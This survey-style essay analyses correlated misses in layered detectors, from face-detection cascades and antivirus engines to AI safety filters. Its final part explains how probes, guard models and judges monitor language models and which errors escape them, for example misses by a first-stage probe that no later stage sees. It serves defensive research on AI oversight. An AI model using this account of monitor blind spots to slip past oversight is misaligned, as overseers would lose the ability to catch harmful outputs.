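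The drawback is that the windows reaching later stages look more like faces than random windows do, so a later stage needs more features or a higher false-alarm rate to keep the same share of faces. Saberian and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Boosting Algorithms for Detector Cascade Learning*, note that late stages sometimes can't meet their targets, and the designer then has to rebuild earlier ones.

The cascade still saves a lot of computation. If each of ten 20-feature stages passes 30% of the windows it receives, the average window needs about 29 features, or 20 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + …), instead of 200. Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten 20-feature stages with a single 200-feature classifier trained on the same examples. The two were about equally accurate, and the cascade was almost ten times as fast.

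The training procedure also limits how many misses accumulate with each new stage. After adding features to a stage, Viola and Jones test the whole cascade built so far and lower the new stage's threshold until the cascade keeps a set share of the faces that the earlier stages kept, so faces lost earlier do not count against the new stage.

The stages probably miss many of the same faces, since they are all trained on the same faces and use the same kind of feature. Viola and Jones report that the detector becomes unreliable when a head tilts sideways by more than about 15 degrees or turns by more than about 45. It also sometimes fails on faces with strong light behind them, and usually fails if something covers the eyes. A face with covered eyes would likely fail several of the 38 stages, but the cascade rejects it at the first stage it fails, so it counts as only one miss.

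Viola and Jones took a majority vote of three complete cascades, trained with different initial non-faces and some different settings. With 10 false detections allowed, voting raised the detection rate from 76.1% to 81.1%. With 95 allowed, the rate rose only from 92.9% to 93.2%, and with 167 it fell slightly, from 93.9% to 93.7%. Viola and Jones attribute the modest benefit to correlation between the detectors' errors.

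### Carrying the score forward

In the original design, the only information passed from one stage to the next is that the window passed, so a window that narrowly passed is treated the same as one that passed easily. In *Boosting Chain Learning for Object Detection*, Xiao, Zhu and Zhang (2003) instead used a "boosting chain", in which each stage builds on the result of the one before. They report that it needed fewer features than a standard cascade and made fewer errors in both training and testing.

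The soft cascade, which Bourdev and Brandt introduced in 2005, abolishes the separate stages. The whole detector is one long weighted vote, and the program keeps a running total as it computes each feature. Zhang and Viola, in *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*, write the total after t features as

s(t) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … + α_t h_t(x)

where x is the window, h_j(x) is the verdict of feature j, and α_j is its weight. The program rejects the window as soon as s(t) falls below a rejection threshold θ(t), which can be different at every step.

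Suppose the first ten features give a backlit face a total of 5, and the next ten contribute −2. A separate second stage with a threshold of 0 would reject the face because it would count only the −2. A soft cascade adds the two scores to get 3, and keeps the face if the rejection threshold at that point is below 3. Strong early evidence can therefore make up for weak evidence later, but evidence that comes after a rejection can't reverse it.

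Setting the thresholds low enough to keep every training face makes the detector very slow. Bourdev and Brandt used an exponential curve to decide how many faces to give up at each step, and different curves gave different compromises between speed and accuracy. In Zhang and Viola's comparison of published results, one version of the soft cascade was very accurate but computed an average of 37.1 features per window. A faster version computed 25 and was much less accurate. Both were slower than the original Viola-Jones detector, which computed 10. The boosting chain was also slower than Viola-Jones, computing 18.1 features per window even though it had only 700 in total.

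Saberian and Vasconcelos compared the two structures more directly by training both with the same algorithm. On a set of 832 faces and 1,664 other windows (the faces also appeared in mirror image), a cascade with separate stages had an error rate of 4.15% and used computation equal to 42.5 features on average. A cascade that carried its score forward had an error rate of 4.51% and used computation equal to 11.7 features. An ordinary classifier that always computed all 50 features had an error rate of 4.03%. When they varied the importance of speed, the cascades that carried scores forward gave the better trade-off between accuracy and speed throughout.

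### Giving up early only on faces that would be lost anyway

Zhang and Viola found a way to make the early misses of a soft cascade overlap completely with those of the full detector, at least on the training data. They start from the observation that even the complete vote will reject some faces, because a final threshold low enough to accept them would also admit too many false alarms. Rejecting those faces early costs nothing. They therefore train the complete detector first, set its final threshold, and then set each rejection threshold as

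θ(t) = the lowest s(t) among training faces that the complete detector accepts

On the training set, no face that passes the final threshold can then fall below an earlier one, so the cascade misses exactly the faces that the complete detector misses. The method doesn't need to assume independence or set targets for individual stages, because it works from the recorded totals of complete detectors.

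Thresholds can be stricter because a face usually produces tens of acceptable windows, slightly shifted or resized, and the detector needs only one of them to find the face. Multiple-instance pruning keeps the best surviving window for each face and allows the others to be rejected. At step t, it finds the highest total among each face's surviving windows and sets θ(t) just below the lowest of these maximums.

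Zhang and Viola trained a detector with 700 features on about 10,000 faces and tested it on 125 of the standard pictures, which contain 483 faces. At a setting that found 94.6% of the faces with 51 false detections, the first method computed an average of 35.8 features per window, compared with 16.1 for multiple-instance pruning. The guarantee covers only the training faces, but Zhang and Viola found no practical loss of accuracy on the test pictures.

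They also applied Bourdev and Brandt's thresholds to the same detector and tested both methods on a harder collection of 3,652 faces. Multiple-instance pruning was the most accurate and used 11.3 features per window. Bourdev and Brandt's most cautious curve used 56.8 and was less accurate. Their most aggressive curve used only 8.5, so it remains an option when speed matters most.

### Choosing the stages together

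The thresholds in a cascade depend on one another. A strict first stage saves computation but misses more of the faces that the whole cascade is allowed to miss, so the later stages have to be more lenient. In 2005, Luo proposed optimising all the thresholds together after training. According to Le and Jones, that method assumes that the stages are statistically independent and guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a solution that no small change would improve. Independence is a poor assumption for stages trained on one another's false alarms, and Saberian and Vasconcelos say it does not hold in practice.

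Their own algorithm, FCBoost, learns the features, the stages and the number of stages together. It minimises

classification loss + η × average computing cost

where η sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for speed. At each step, the algorithm adds the feature that most reduces this sum, in whichever stage it helps most, and creates a new stage if that reduces the sum further. A cost-sensitive version gives misses more weight than false alarms and increases that weight if the cascade is losing too many faces. The algorithm can still get stuck in a local optimum, since it can't undo a decision to add a stage.

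In Saberian and Vasconcelos's face tests, FCBoost found 91% of faces with 100 false detections and computed 11.4 features per window. A Viola-Jones cascade they trained themselves found 83% and computed 45.3. The cascade Viola and Jones published did much better, finding 92.9% with 95 false detections and computing about 10. The tests therefore show what joint learning gained under Saberian and Vasconcelos's training conditions, but not that FCBoost was better than the original cascade.

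They compared two pedestrian-detection cascades built on the same kinds of image features. At one false alarm per ten pictures, FCBoost missed 23% of the pedestrians and took 0.80 seconds per picture, while the soft cascade missed 30% and took 0.85 seconds.

Le and Jones optimise the thresholds for a limited energy supply and test their method on sound sensors rather than pictures. They report up to 4 times fewer misses and 1.7 times fewer false alarms for the same energy. But they compared it with a system that periodically switched its sensors off, so these figures do not measure the benefit of choosing thresholds jointly instead of one by one. They say their method does not assume independent stages, but it updates the probability of a target by multiplying in each stage's evidence separately, which is correct only if the measurements are independent given whether the target is present.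 In a companion paper, *Feature-Sharing in Cascade Detection Systems with Multiple Applications* (2017), they argue that under mild conditions a cascade would gain nothing from letting early stages declare detections.

### Cascades for microscope images

Cascades are still attractive where targets are rare and a thorough check takes a lot of computation. For the same reason, some AI filters run a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, before a larger model. Whole-brain images are an extreme case, since they can contain as many pixels as the Milky Way has stars. In the two-level detector that Athey and colleagues analysed in 2025, the coarse image has half the resolution of the fine one, so in three dimensions the second detector checks eight fine blocks for each coarse block the first one flags.

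Let p be the chance that a fine block contains an object. The coarse detector has detection rate β₁ and false-alarm rate α₁, the fine detector has β₀ and α₀, and there are n fine blocks. Athey and colleagues derive

detection rate = β₁β₀

false-alarm rate = (1 − p)⁷α₁α₀ + (1 − (1 − p)⁷)β₁α₀

expected calls to the fine detector = [β₁ + (1 − p)⁸(α₁ − β₁)]n

The false-alarm formula has two terms because an empty fine block can reach the fine detector in two ways. If its seven neighbours are also empty, the coarse detector must have raised a false alarm. If a neighbour contains an object, the coarse detector correctly flagged the larger block, and the empty parts of that block were passed on with the object.

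In the earlier example, detection rates of 80% and 85% gave a combined rate of 68%. If the detectors' false-alarm rates are 10% and 5%, and 1% of the fine blocks contain an object, the cascade wrongly flags 0.74% of the empty blocks. Multiplying the two false-alarm rates would give 0.5%. The fine detector examines only about 15% of the blocks.

The experiments used the same fine detector alone and in the cascade:

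| Images | Seconds, fine detector alone | Seconds, cascade | Share found, fine detector alone | Share found, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a mouse hippocampus | 837 | 386 | 86% | 86% |
| Neurons across a mouse brain | 13,484 | 3,396 | 61% | 56% |
| Mitochondria in a worm | 601 | 382 | 81% | 81% |
| Nuclei of human cells | 1,263 | 569 | 91% | 90% |

On a fifth set, of tissue slides, the cascade took 40% less time, and its output differed from the fine detector's on fewer than 1% of pixels. Time savings across all five sets ranged from 36% to 75%. There is less evidence on misses for the neurons, because the two test images contained only 7 and 18 labelled cells, and the drop from 61% to 56% represents a single cell.

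The first two formulas assume that the detectors err independently once the true contents of a block are fixed. Athey and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption with Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty. The formula for the number of calls doesn't need it, because that formula involves only the coarse detector, but it does assume that objects are scattered independently among the blocks. Athey and colleagues leave a comparison of predicted and measured accuracy for future work. They also warn that training the coarse detector on a shrunken copy of the fine detector's data would probably make the two more dependent. The cascade might then miss fewer objects, but the fine detector could also become worse at removing the coarse detector's false alarms.

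### Separate stages in current detectors

In 2014, Saberian and Vasconcelos described the Viola-Jones detector as popular in digital cameras and mobile phones. Neural networks were by then replacing hand-designed features, and for a time researchers also built cascades from small networks, including one for faces in 2015. Most current detectors instead run one large network over the whole picture and score every position from the features it computes. Long chains of separately trained stages are now uncommon in general-purpose detection, although Athey and colleagues' experiments show that a short chain can still save time on very large images.

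Some modern detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, still use two steps. The first proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies each region. Both steps use the same network features, so they may miss the same objects and accept the same background patterns.

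## How far do intrusion detectors and antivirus engines miss the same attacks?

Viola and Jones trained each stage of a cascade on the mistakes of earlier stages. Companies that protect a computer network can rarely do this because they buy finished products from different vendors, who did not design them to cover each other's gaps. Several research groups have run dozens of these products on the same attacks and counted the shared misses. Some pairs of products had almost independent misses, but in one test eight attacks got past all nine firewalls.

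### How the detectors work

An intrusion detector watches the traffic on a network, or the activity on one computer, for signs of an attack. An antivirus engine does the same for files. A signature-based detector compares each packet or file with a list of rules that its vendor has written for known attacks. A rule might specify a protocol, a port and a sequence of bytes, and the detector raises an alarm when all three match. If the list has no rule for an attack, the detector misses it every time until the vendor writes one. Snort and Suricata, two open-source network detectors, work mainly this way.

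An anomaly-based detector builds a model of normal activity, such as how much data each computer sends and at what hours. It scores new activity by how far it differs from that model and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Because it needs no list of known attacks, it can flag new ones, but it misses attacks that look like ordinary work and raises false alarms when something harmless changes, such as the time of the nightly backup.

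Defenders can connect two detectors in parallel or in series. In parallel, both examine all the traffic and either can raise the alarm (the OR rule). In series, the second examines only what the first has flagged, and the system raises an alarm only if the second confirms it (the AND rule).

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network carries a million events a day, of which 100 are attacks. Detector A misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. It reports 90 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is true. This is the base-rate problem: when attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. In general,

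true alarms / false alarms = (attacks / harmless events) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

For A, this is (100 / 999,900) × (0.90 / 0.01), or about 0.009. An alarm from A multiplies the odds of an attack by 90, but the odds before it were only about 1 to 10,000.

Suppose detector B, with the same error rates, checks A's alarms. If the two err independently, B multiplies the odds by another 90, to 0.81. In general, the multiplier is B's detection rate on A's true alarms divided by its false-alarm rate on A's false alarms. If B confirms 90% of A's true alarms but also 30% of its false ones, the multiplier falls from 90 to 3.

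| Arrangement | Attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A confirmed by B, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| A confirmed by B, 30% of A's false alarms shared | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| A or B, independent errors | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Both detectors may raise the same false alarm, for example when a company scans its own computers for weaknesses and the scan looks like an attack.

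Requiring B to confirm A's alarms also increases misses. If their errors are independent, B dismisses 9 of the 90 attacks that A found, so the number missed rises from 10 to 19. A defender could keep the dismissed alarms to investigate later, but those 9 attacks would be among about 9,900 false alarms. The parallel arrangement finds 9 more attacks than A alone, but adds about 1,100 false alarms for each.

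### Antivirus engines and 1,599 malware files

Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, used malware from a network of honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. Between February and August 2008, the honeypots captured 1,599 working malware files. The researchers submitted each file to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many vendors' signature engines, then resubmitted it every day for 30 days and recorded the verdicts of 32 engines.

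The engines missed the malware in 11.6% of all scans. The best engine missed only one of the 1,599 files, on about 13 of its daily scans. At least 21 engines missed the hardest file at some point.

Some of the misses were relapses, in which an engine failed to detect a file it had detected earlier. One engine relapsed on 586 files. Gashi and colleagues suggest that a vendor might cause a relapse by deleting a signature that triggers false alarms. A second engine may cover relapses well, because two vendors need not make the same change at the same time. In one example, two engines each missed the same file on several days, but both missed it on only one day.

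Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, used the same data to count how many combinations of engines would have caught every file in every scan if an alarm from any one engine were enough. They left out the six worst engines, which each failed in more than 10% of scans, to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining engines.

| Engines combined | Possible combinations | Combinations with no misses | Share |
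|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 325 | 80 | 25% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 1,353 | 52% |
| 4 | 14,950 | 10,985 | 73% |
| 5 | 65,780 | 57,033 | 87% |

No file got past 15 of the 26 engines on the same day, so any 15 together would have caught every file. Even with the worst pair, both engines missed the file in fewer than 1% of scans.

The engines' misses still overlapped more than the multiplication rule predicts. Bishop and colleagues sort the miss rates into bands, with sixteen engines missing less than 1% and the other ten missing between 1% and 10%. If a pair includes one of the better engines, the product of its miss rates is below 0.1%, so only the 45 pairs of weaker engines could have a predicted joint miss rate of 0.1% or more. The observed joint miss rate was that high for 131 pairs, so at least 86 pairs shared more misses than predicted.

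The 80 perfect pairs are compatible with this overlap. The best engine missed only one file, so it formed a perfect pair with any engine that always caught that file. A perfect record is also weaker evidence than the number of scans suggests. Much malware alters its content each time it spreads, so two copies look like different files. Of the 1,599 files, 1,054 appeared only once and were probably altered copies, which Gashi and colleagues could sort into 81 families. If each family counts once, at most 626 different cases remain. By the rule of three, a perfect record on 626 cases is compatible with a joint miss rate of up to about 0.5%, compared with 0.006% if all 47,970 daily scans were independent tests.

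### Eight exploits that passed nine firewalls

*Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) analysed a wider range of products, using tests by the company NSS Labs. The company's engineers launched exploits (code or data that takes advantage of a weakness in software) at 37 security products from 24 vendors to see which ones each product blocked. Some were endpoint products, which run on users' computers. The others were network products, either firewalls or intrusion prevention systems, which are intrusion detectors that also block what they flag. The network products faced 1,486 exploits in 2012 and 1,711 in 2013, but the endpoint products faced only 43.

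No single product blocked every exploit, and only 19 of the 606 pairs of products did. In 91% of the pairs, the two products missed the same exploits more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

| Products compared | Pairs | Average miss rate | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint products, 2012 | 78 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% | 1.3 |
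| Intrusion prevention systems, 2012 | 120 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% | 2.6 |
| Firewalls, 2012 | 28 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% | 1.4 |
| Firewalls, 2013 | 36 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% | 5.8 |
| Intrusion prevention with 2012 firewalls | 128 | 5.6% and 8.9% | 0.50% | 1.07% | 2.2 |

Some pairs were much worse than these averages. For 58 of the pairs, the joint miss rate was more than ten times the prediction, and for one it was 87 times. Mixing types of product did not remove the overlap (last row).

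The endpoint products look the least dependent in this table, but their high miss rates limit how large their ratio can be. When two products each miss 45% of attacks, their joint miss rate can't be more than about 2.2 times the rate expected if their misses were independent. The averages imply a φ of about 0.2 for both the endpoint products and the 2013 firewalls. Because the firewalls individually miss fewer attacks, this modest correlation makes their joint miss rate almost six times the rate expected under independence, compared with about 1.25 times for the endpoint products.

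A few exploits accounted for much of the overlap in what the 2013 firewalls missed. All nine firewalls missed the same eight exploits, some of which attacked widely used software such as a web browser. If nine firewalls each missed 4% of exploits independently, the chance that all nine would miss a given exploit would be less than one in a trillion. In an average pair, both firewalls missed about 15 exploits, so those eight made up more than half of the pair's joint misses. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when most attacks are easy to detect and a few are very hard.

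Frei attributes the shared misses to vendors buying threat information from the same sources. That is plausible, since a signature can't exist for an attack that the supplier overlooked, but we can't tell from counts of shared misses whether this is the cause or whether the attacks are hard to recognise for other reasons. Comparisons between different tests have another weakness, because some products took part in more than one test and a few pairs may therefore consist of a product and its own later version. The comparison of the nine 2013 firewalls with one another does not have this problem.

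### Layers against drive-by downloads

In a drive-by download, a web page installs malware on a visitor's computer without permission. The attack leaves traces in the email the victim receives, the link they follow, the data their computer exchanges with a server and the new file on it. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo recorded all of these traces for each attack to compare products that examine different ones.

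Their system opened links from a million spam emails a day in virtual machines with known weaknesses, and treated any new program file as proof of an attack. Over five and a half weeks, it recorded 1,463 infections from 730 emails. Many emails were slight variations of each other, so the researchers grouped them into 36 clusters. A product got credit for a cluster only if it flagged every attack in it.

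The best antivirus product missed 7 of the 36 clusters. The best domain reputation system, which checks whether a web address has a bad history, missed 14. Both missed the same 3 clusters, while independent misses would give an expected overlap of 7 × 14 / 36 = 2.7. The two layers look almost independent, but with only 36 clusters, the 95% interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 2% to 22%. Snort missed 9 clusters but caught 2 of the 3 that the pair missed. SpamAssassin, an email filter, missed 5 but caught all 3, which is unsurprising because every attack in the study arrived as spam.

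The researchers also sent harmless copies of the emails to 360 people, of whom 17 clicked the link. On average, 14 products caught each cluster that fooled someone, close to the average of 15 for all clusters. People who ignore suspicious links may therefore be a useful extra layer, although 17 clicks are too few to measure how far people and products miss the same emails.

Across all pairs of products, the correlations were slightly positive on average, and some were negative. Boggs and colleagues conclude that products which seem redundant could improve security considerably. But they understate the effect of a small correlation. In their example, one product catches 90% of attacks and another catches 80%, with a correlation of 0.2. They expect the pair to catch slightly less than the 98% it would catch if the products' misses were independent. The equation for φ gives 95.6%, so the pair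 would miss 4.4% of attacks instead of 2%.

### Pairs of intrusion detectors

*Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth* (Algaith, 2019) studied nine intrusion detector set-ups (36 possible pairs) protecting three web applications. Under the OR rule, combining detectors that work in different ways raised the detection rate significantly and the false-alarm rate by less.

A second detector can raise the detection rate by more than the false-alarm rate and still add many more false alarms than detections. Suppose it raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 0.1 points. On the network with a million events a day, it would find 9 more attacks and raise 1,000 more false alarms.

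Other work from City, University of London looks for the origin of such differences in the detectors' rules. *Diversity in Open Source Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gashi and Ul Asad, 2018) tracked the rules and blacklisted internet addresses in three standard configurations of Snort and one of Suricata from May to October 2017. Comparing rule lists can show a designer how two detectors differ, but it doesn't give the joint miss rate. Two different rules may catch the same attack, and both detectors will miss an attack that neither has a rule for, however much their lists differ elsewhere.

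To find out which attacks a set of rules detects, researchers have to run it on traffic that contains known attacks. In *A Perspective-Retrospective Analysis of Diversity in Signature-Based Open-Source Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023) ran Snort and Suricata rules from 2017 to 2020 on labelled traffic from 2017 and 2018. Because they used rules from before and after the date of the traffic, their method can distinguish attacks that a detector catches after an update from those it continues to miss.

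### How many detectors should agree?

With more than two detectors, the designer can also require a certain number of them to agree. Frei lists how many exploits got past a given number of products. The table uses these counts to show how many exploits each voting rule would have missed in each of the four groups.

| Rule for raising an alarm | 13 endpoint products (43 exploits) | 16 intrusion prevention systems (1,486) | 8 firewalls, 2012 (1,486) | 9 firewalls, 2013 (1,711) |
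|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single product flags | 9 | 16 | 16 | 31 |
| Any one flags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| At least two flag | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A majority flags | 16 | 9 | 23 | 18 |
| All flag | 39 | 716 | 752 | 392 |

Requiring two products to agree instead of one would have missed almost no additional exploits in these large groups, because hardly any exploit was caught by exactly one product. A majority vote did better than the best single product in two groups and worse in the other two. Requiring all products to agree missed between 23% and 91% of the exploits.

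We can't tell from the exploits how each rule would affect false alarms, so suppose five detectors watch the network with a million events, and each again misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. In one version, all their errors are independent. In the other, 5 of the 100 attacks get past all five detectors and 3,000 harmless events set off all five, while the remaining errors are independent.

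| Detectors that must flag | Attacks missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Attacks missed, some shared errors | False alarms, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.001 | 49,005 | 5.0 | 37,508 |
| At least two | 0.05 | 980 | 5.0 | 3,484 |
| At least three (a majority) | 0.9 | 10 | 5.1 | 3,003 |
| All five | 41 | 0 | 27.5 | 3,000 |

About 91% of a majority vote's alarms are true if the detectors' errors are independent, but only about 3% are true with the shared errors. Requiring two detectors to agree still removes most of the false alarms, but no voting rule can remove the 3,000 false alarms that all five raise or catch the 5 attacks that all five miss.

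A vote also treats every detector alike, although some are more reliable than others. Algaith therefore examined "optimal adjudication", which chooses when to raise an alarm to minimise the total loss from misses and false alarms. For each pattern of flags, such as "A and C but not B", the designer estimates how often it comes from an attack and sets the system to raise an alarm if the expected loss from a miss is higher than that from a false alarm. This reduced the total loss significantly compared with OR, AND and majority voting. The method does not assume that the detectors are independent, because it uses the recorded patterns, but five detectors can produce 32 patterns and some may be too rare to estimate.

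### Delays, shared samples and other limits

The result of a test depends heavily on its date. In the drive-by study, the average product caught 11.3 of the 36 clusters at its first scan and 27.3 after later scans. When a product detected an attack it had first missed, the delay averaged 5.7 days. Two average products with independent errors would both have missed 47% of the clusters at the first scan, but only 6% after the updates. A tester who uses week-old attacks will therefore greatly overstate the protection that users had on the first day. Bishop and colleagues point out that running products in parallel reduces the delay, because the user is exposed only until the fastest vendor writes a signature.

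Vendors also don't write their signatures independently. VirusTotal gives all of them the samples that few engines detect, so testing a file there may help an engine detect it the next day. If a vendor adds a signature merely because its competitors flag a file, their agreement reflects one judgement rather than several. Such copying can reduce joint misses when the original verdict is right, but it also spreads false alarms and can't help with an attack that nobody has flagged.

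The engines on VirusTotal may also perform differently from the products people install. Gashi and colleagues tested only the signature engines, but antivirus products also have other components, such as those that watch how a program behaves. Algaith compared nine vendors' full products with their VirusTotal versions and found that, surprisingly, the VirusTotal versions did better in most cases.

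Running two products on one machine can even cause misses that neither would have alone. Sullivan and Locasto, in *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, installed two antivirus products together and gave them standard harmless test files. The combination caused a failure to detect in about 5% of the tests and a failure to protect in about 25%. Studies that scan files separately with each engine can't reveal this interference. The rule that adding a stage to an OR system never increases misses holds only if the stages don't interfere with each other.

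The attacks behind these counts are also old and limited in variety. The malware files date from 2008 and came from self-spreading programs. The firewall tests ended in 2013 and included no exploits for previously unknown weaknesses. Signature-based products would probably share more misses on new attacks, because no vendor would have written a rule for them yet. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Open-Source Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alzahrani, Alsharif and Krichen, 2025) evaluated Snort, Suricata and a third detector, Zeek, for smaller companies. A company running two of them together would still need a count of the attacks both miss on traffic like its own.

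## How do layered filters for AI systems combine rules, probes and model judges?

Companies that run language models filter inputs and outputs, and like network defenders, they can choose between hand-written rules and learned detectors. AI filters can also use the protected model's internal calculations, which contain clues about the text it is processing.

### One request and six kinds of filter

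Suppose a user asks an AI agent to fix a failed database backup. A rule layer and a guard model first check the prompt. While the agent's language model processes the prompt, a probe reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The agent then proposes to delete an old backup to free disk space. The rule layer checks this command, and a model judge compares it with the user's request. If the judge's verdict is uncertain, a human decides. Finally, another guard model checks the agent's reply. Few systems have all these layers, but most use some of them.

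| Layer | What it reads | Cost | What it is good at | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | Text of a prompt or command | Almost none | Known signatures | Harm without a listed signature |
| Probe | Activations the model computes anyway | Almost none | Screening all traffic | Harm that the activations don't reveal |
| Guard model on the prompt | The prompt | A call to a smaller model | Harm described in its policy | Harm that appears only in the response |
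| Guard model on the response | The response, sometimes with the prompt | Repeated checks as the response grows | Harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts | Harm outside its policy |
| Model judge | A text or action and its context | A call to a large model | Intent and unfamiliar cases | Facts missing from the context |
| Human or account-level review | A case and the user's history | Staff time | Patterns across many requests | Cases that nobody sends for review |

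A rule layer can catch every fault of one type and miss every fault of another. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a checker with eight rules examined records of agents' work and caught every fault of four types but none of the other two. A rule written afterwards caught all 50 faults in which an agent had used the wrong tool. It raised no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the original rules had passed.

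Probes need very little computation because they read activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

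Probes can also be about as accurate as a guard model. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached probes to a small language model and tested them on a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Their best probe scored 88.6 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The guard model WildGuard scored 88.9. The probe added 35 million parameters to a model that was already running, while WildGuard has 7 billion and needs a separate call.

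Human reviewers can handle only a small share of the traffic. If the automatic layers flag 0.05% of 10 million exchanges a day, reviewers have 5,000 cases a day to check.

All these layers also depend on the software that delivers the text to them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found during development that faults in this software could let attacks through no matter how good the classifiers were. Such a fault can cause every layer to miss the same case.

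### Which errors of the first stage are final?

Designers add layers either to catch more harm or to save computation. The first version of Anthropic's filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used an OR rule: one guard model checked the prompt, another checked the response, and either could stop the exchange. If the prompt guard missed a harmful request, the response guard could still catch the harmful answer. The two guards added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and made it refuse another 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

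OpenAI has used layers to save computation. Its system card for GPT-5, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote it, describes the first layer as a "fast, topical classifier model" that decides whether content is related to biology. Only content that the classifier selects goes to a second check, which uses more computation. If the classifier fails to recognise a dangerous text as biology, the text never reaches the second check, so a better second check would not catch it.

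Three systems published in 2026 differ in which first-stage errors a later stage can correct. Constitutional Classifiers++ is Anthropic's successor to its 2025 filters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system. Yang, who also measured the overlap between rules and judges, designed the third system, which checks the actions of AI agents and is described in *AgentTrust* (2026).

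| System | First stage | Can a later stage catch what it missed? | Can a later stage remove its false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Probe | No | Yes |
| Gemini probes | Probe | Only if the probe was unsure | Only if the probe was unsure |
| AgentTrust, in its usual mode | Rule layer | Yes | No |

Constitutional Classifiers++ therefore behaves much like an AND system, and AgentTrust much like an OR system. The Gemini system is a deferral cascade whose first stage can either clear or flag a prompt outright.

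### Cheap monitors from reused activations

Anthropic researchers had already looked for a cheaper first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested probes on prompts about biological weapons. Their simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so a harmful sentence in a long document hardly changed the result. Another probe scored each token and kept a running average:

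A(t) = 0.5 × s(t) + 0.5 × A(t − 1)

where s(t) is the score of token t. The probe's final score is the highest value that A reaches. If three tokens in a row score 1 and the other 997 score 0, the ordinary average is 0.003, but the running average reaches 0.875.

The running-average probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that would add 2% to the main model's compute. The researchers estimated that the probe would add about 0.1%, although this figure is only illustrative because the model's design is confidential. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. This classifier would add about 4% and performed roughly as well as a separate one that would add 25%.

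They then used these monitors as the first stage of a cascade, with the most expensive classifier as the second. The first stage could clear a prompt or pass it on, so

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. The best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as running the large classifier on everything, without a significant loss in performance.

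At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors. They say the first stage clears many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, but few attacks that it would have caught. This is the usual benefit of an AND rule, and we can't infer from it how many attacks both stages miss.

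### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues developed the 2026 system by building and testing four designs in turn. The first had separate guards for the prompt and the response, like the 2025 filters. The second replaced them with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the response as the model writes it, together with the prompt. This helps because some responses are recognisably harmful only if one knows the prompt. The third put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one, and the fourth replaced the smaller one with a probe.

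| Design | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The formula for total compute explains most of the final saving. In the third design, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. In the fourth design, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the measured saving. Anthropic's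 *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the added compute as about 1% of that used to run the model.

The probe computes a score for each token as the model writes:

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

where a(t) contains the activations from every layer of the model, and w and b are learned. During training, each score is averaged with those of the 15 tokens before it, so that a single odd token can't raise an alarm.

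The training labels show only whether an exchange as a whole is harmful. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to give those high scores too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(z̄(t)), where z̄(t) is the averaged score. The positions that look most harmful then dominate the training, and the probe gets little penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop a response.

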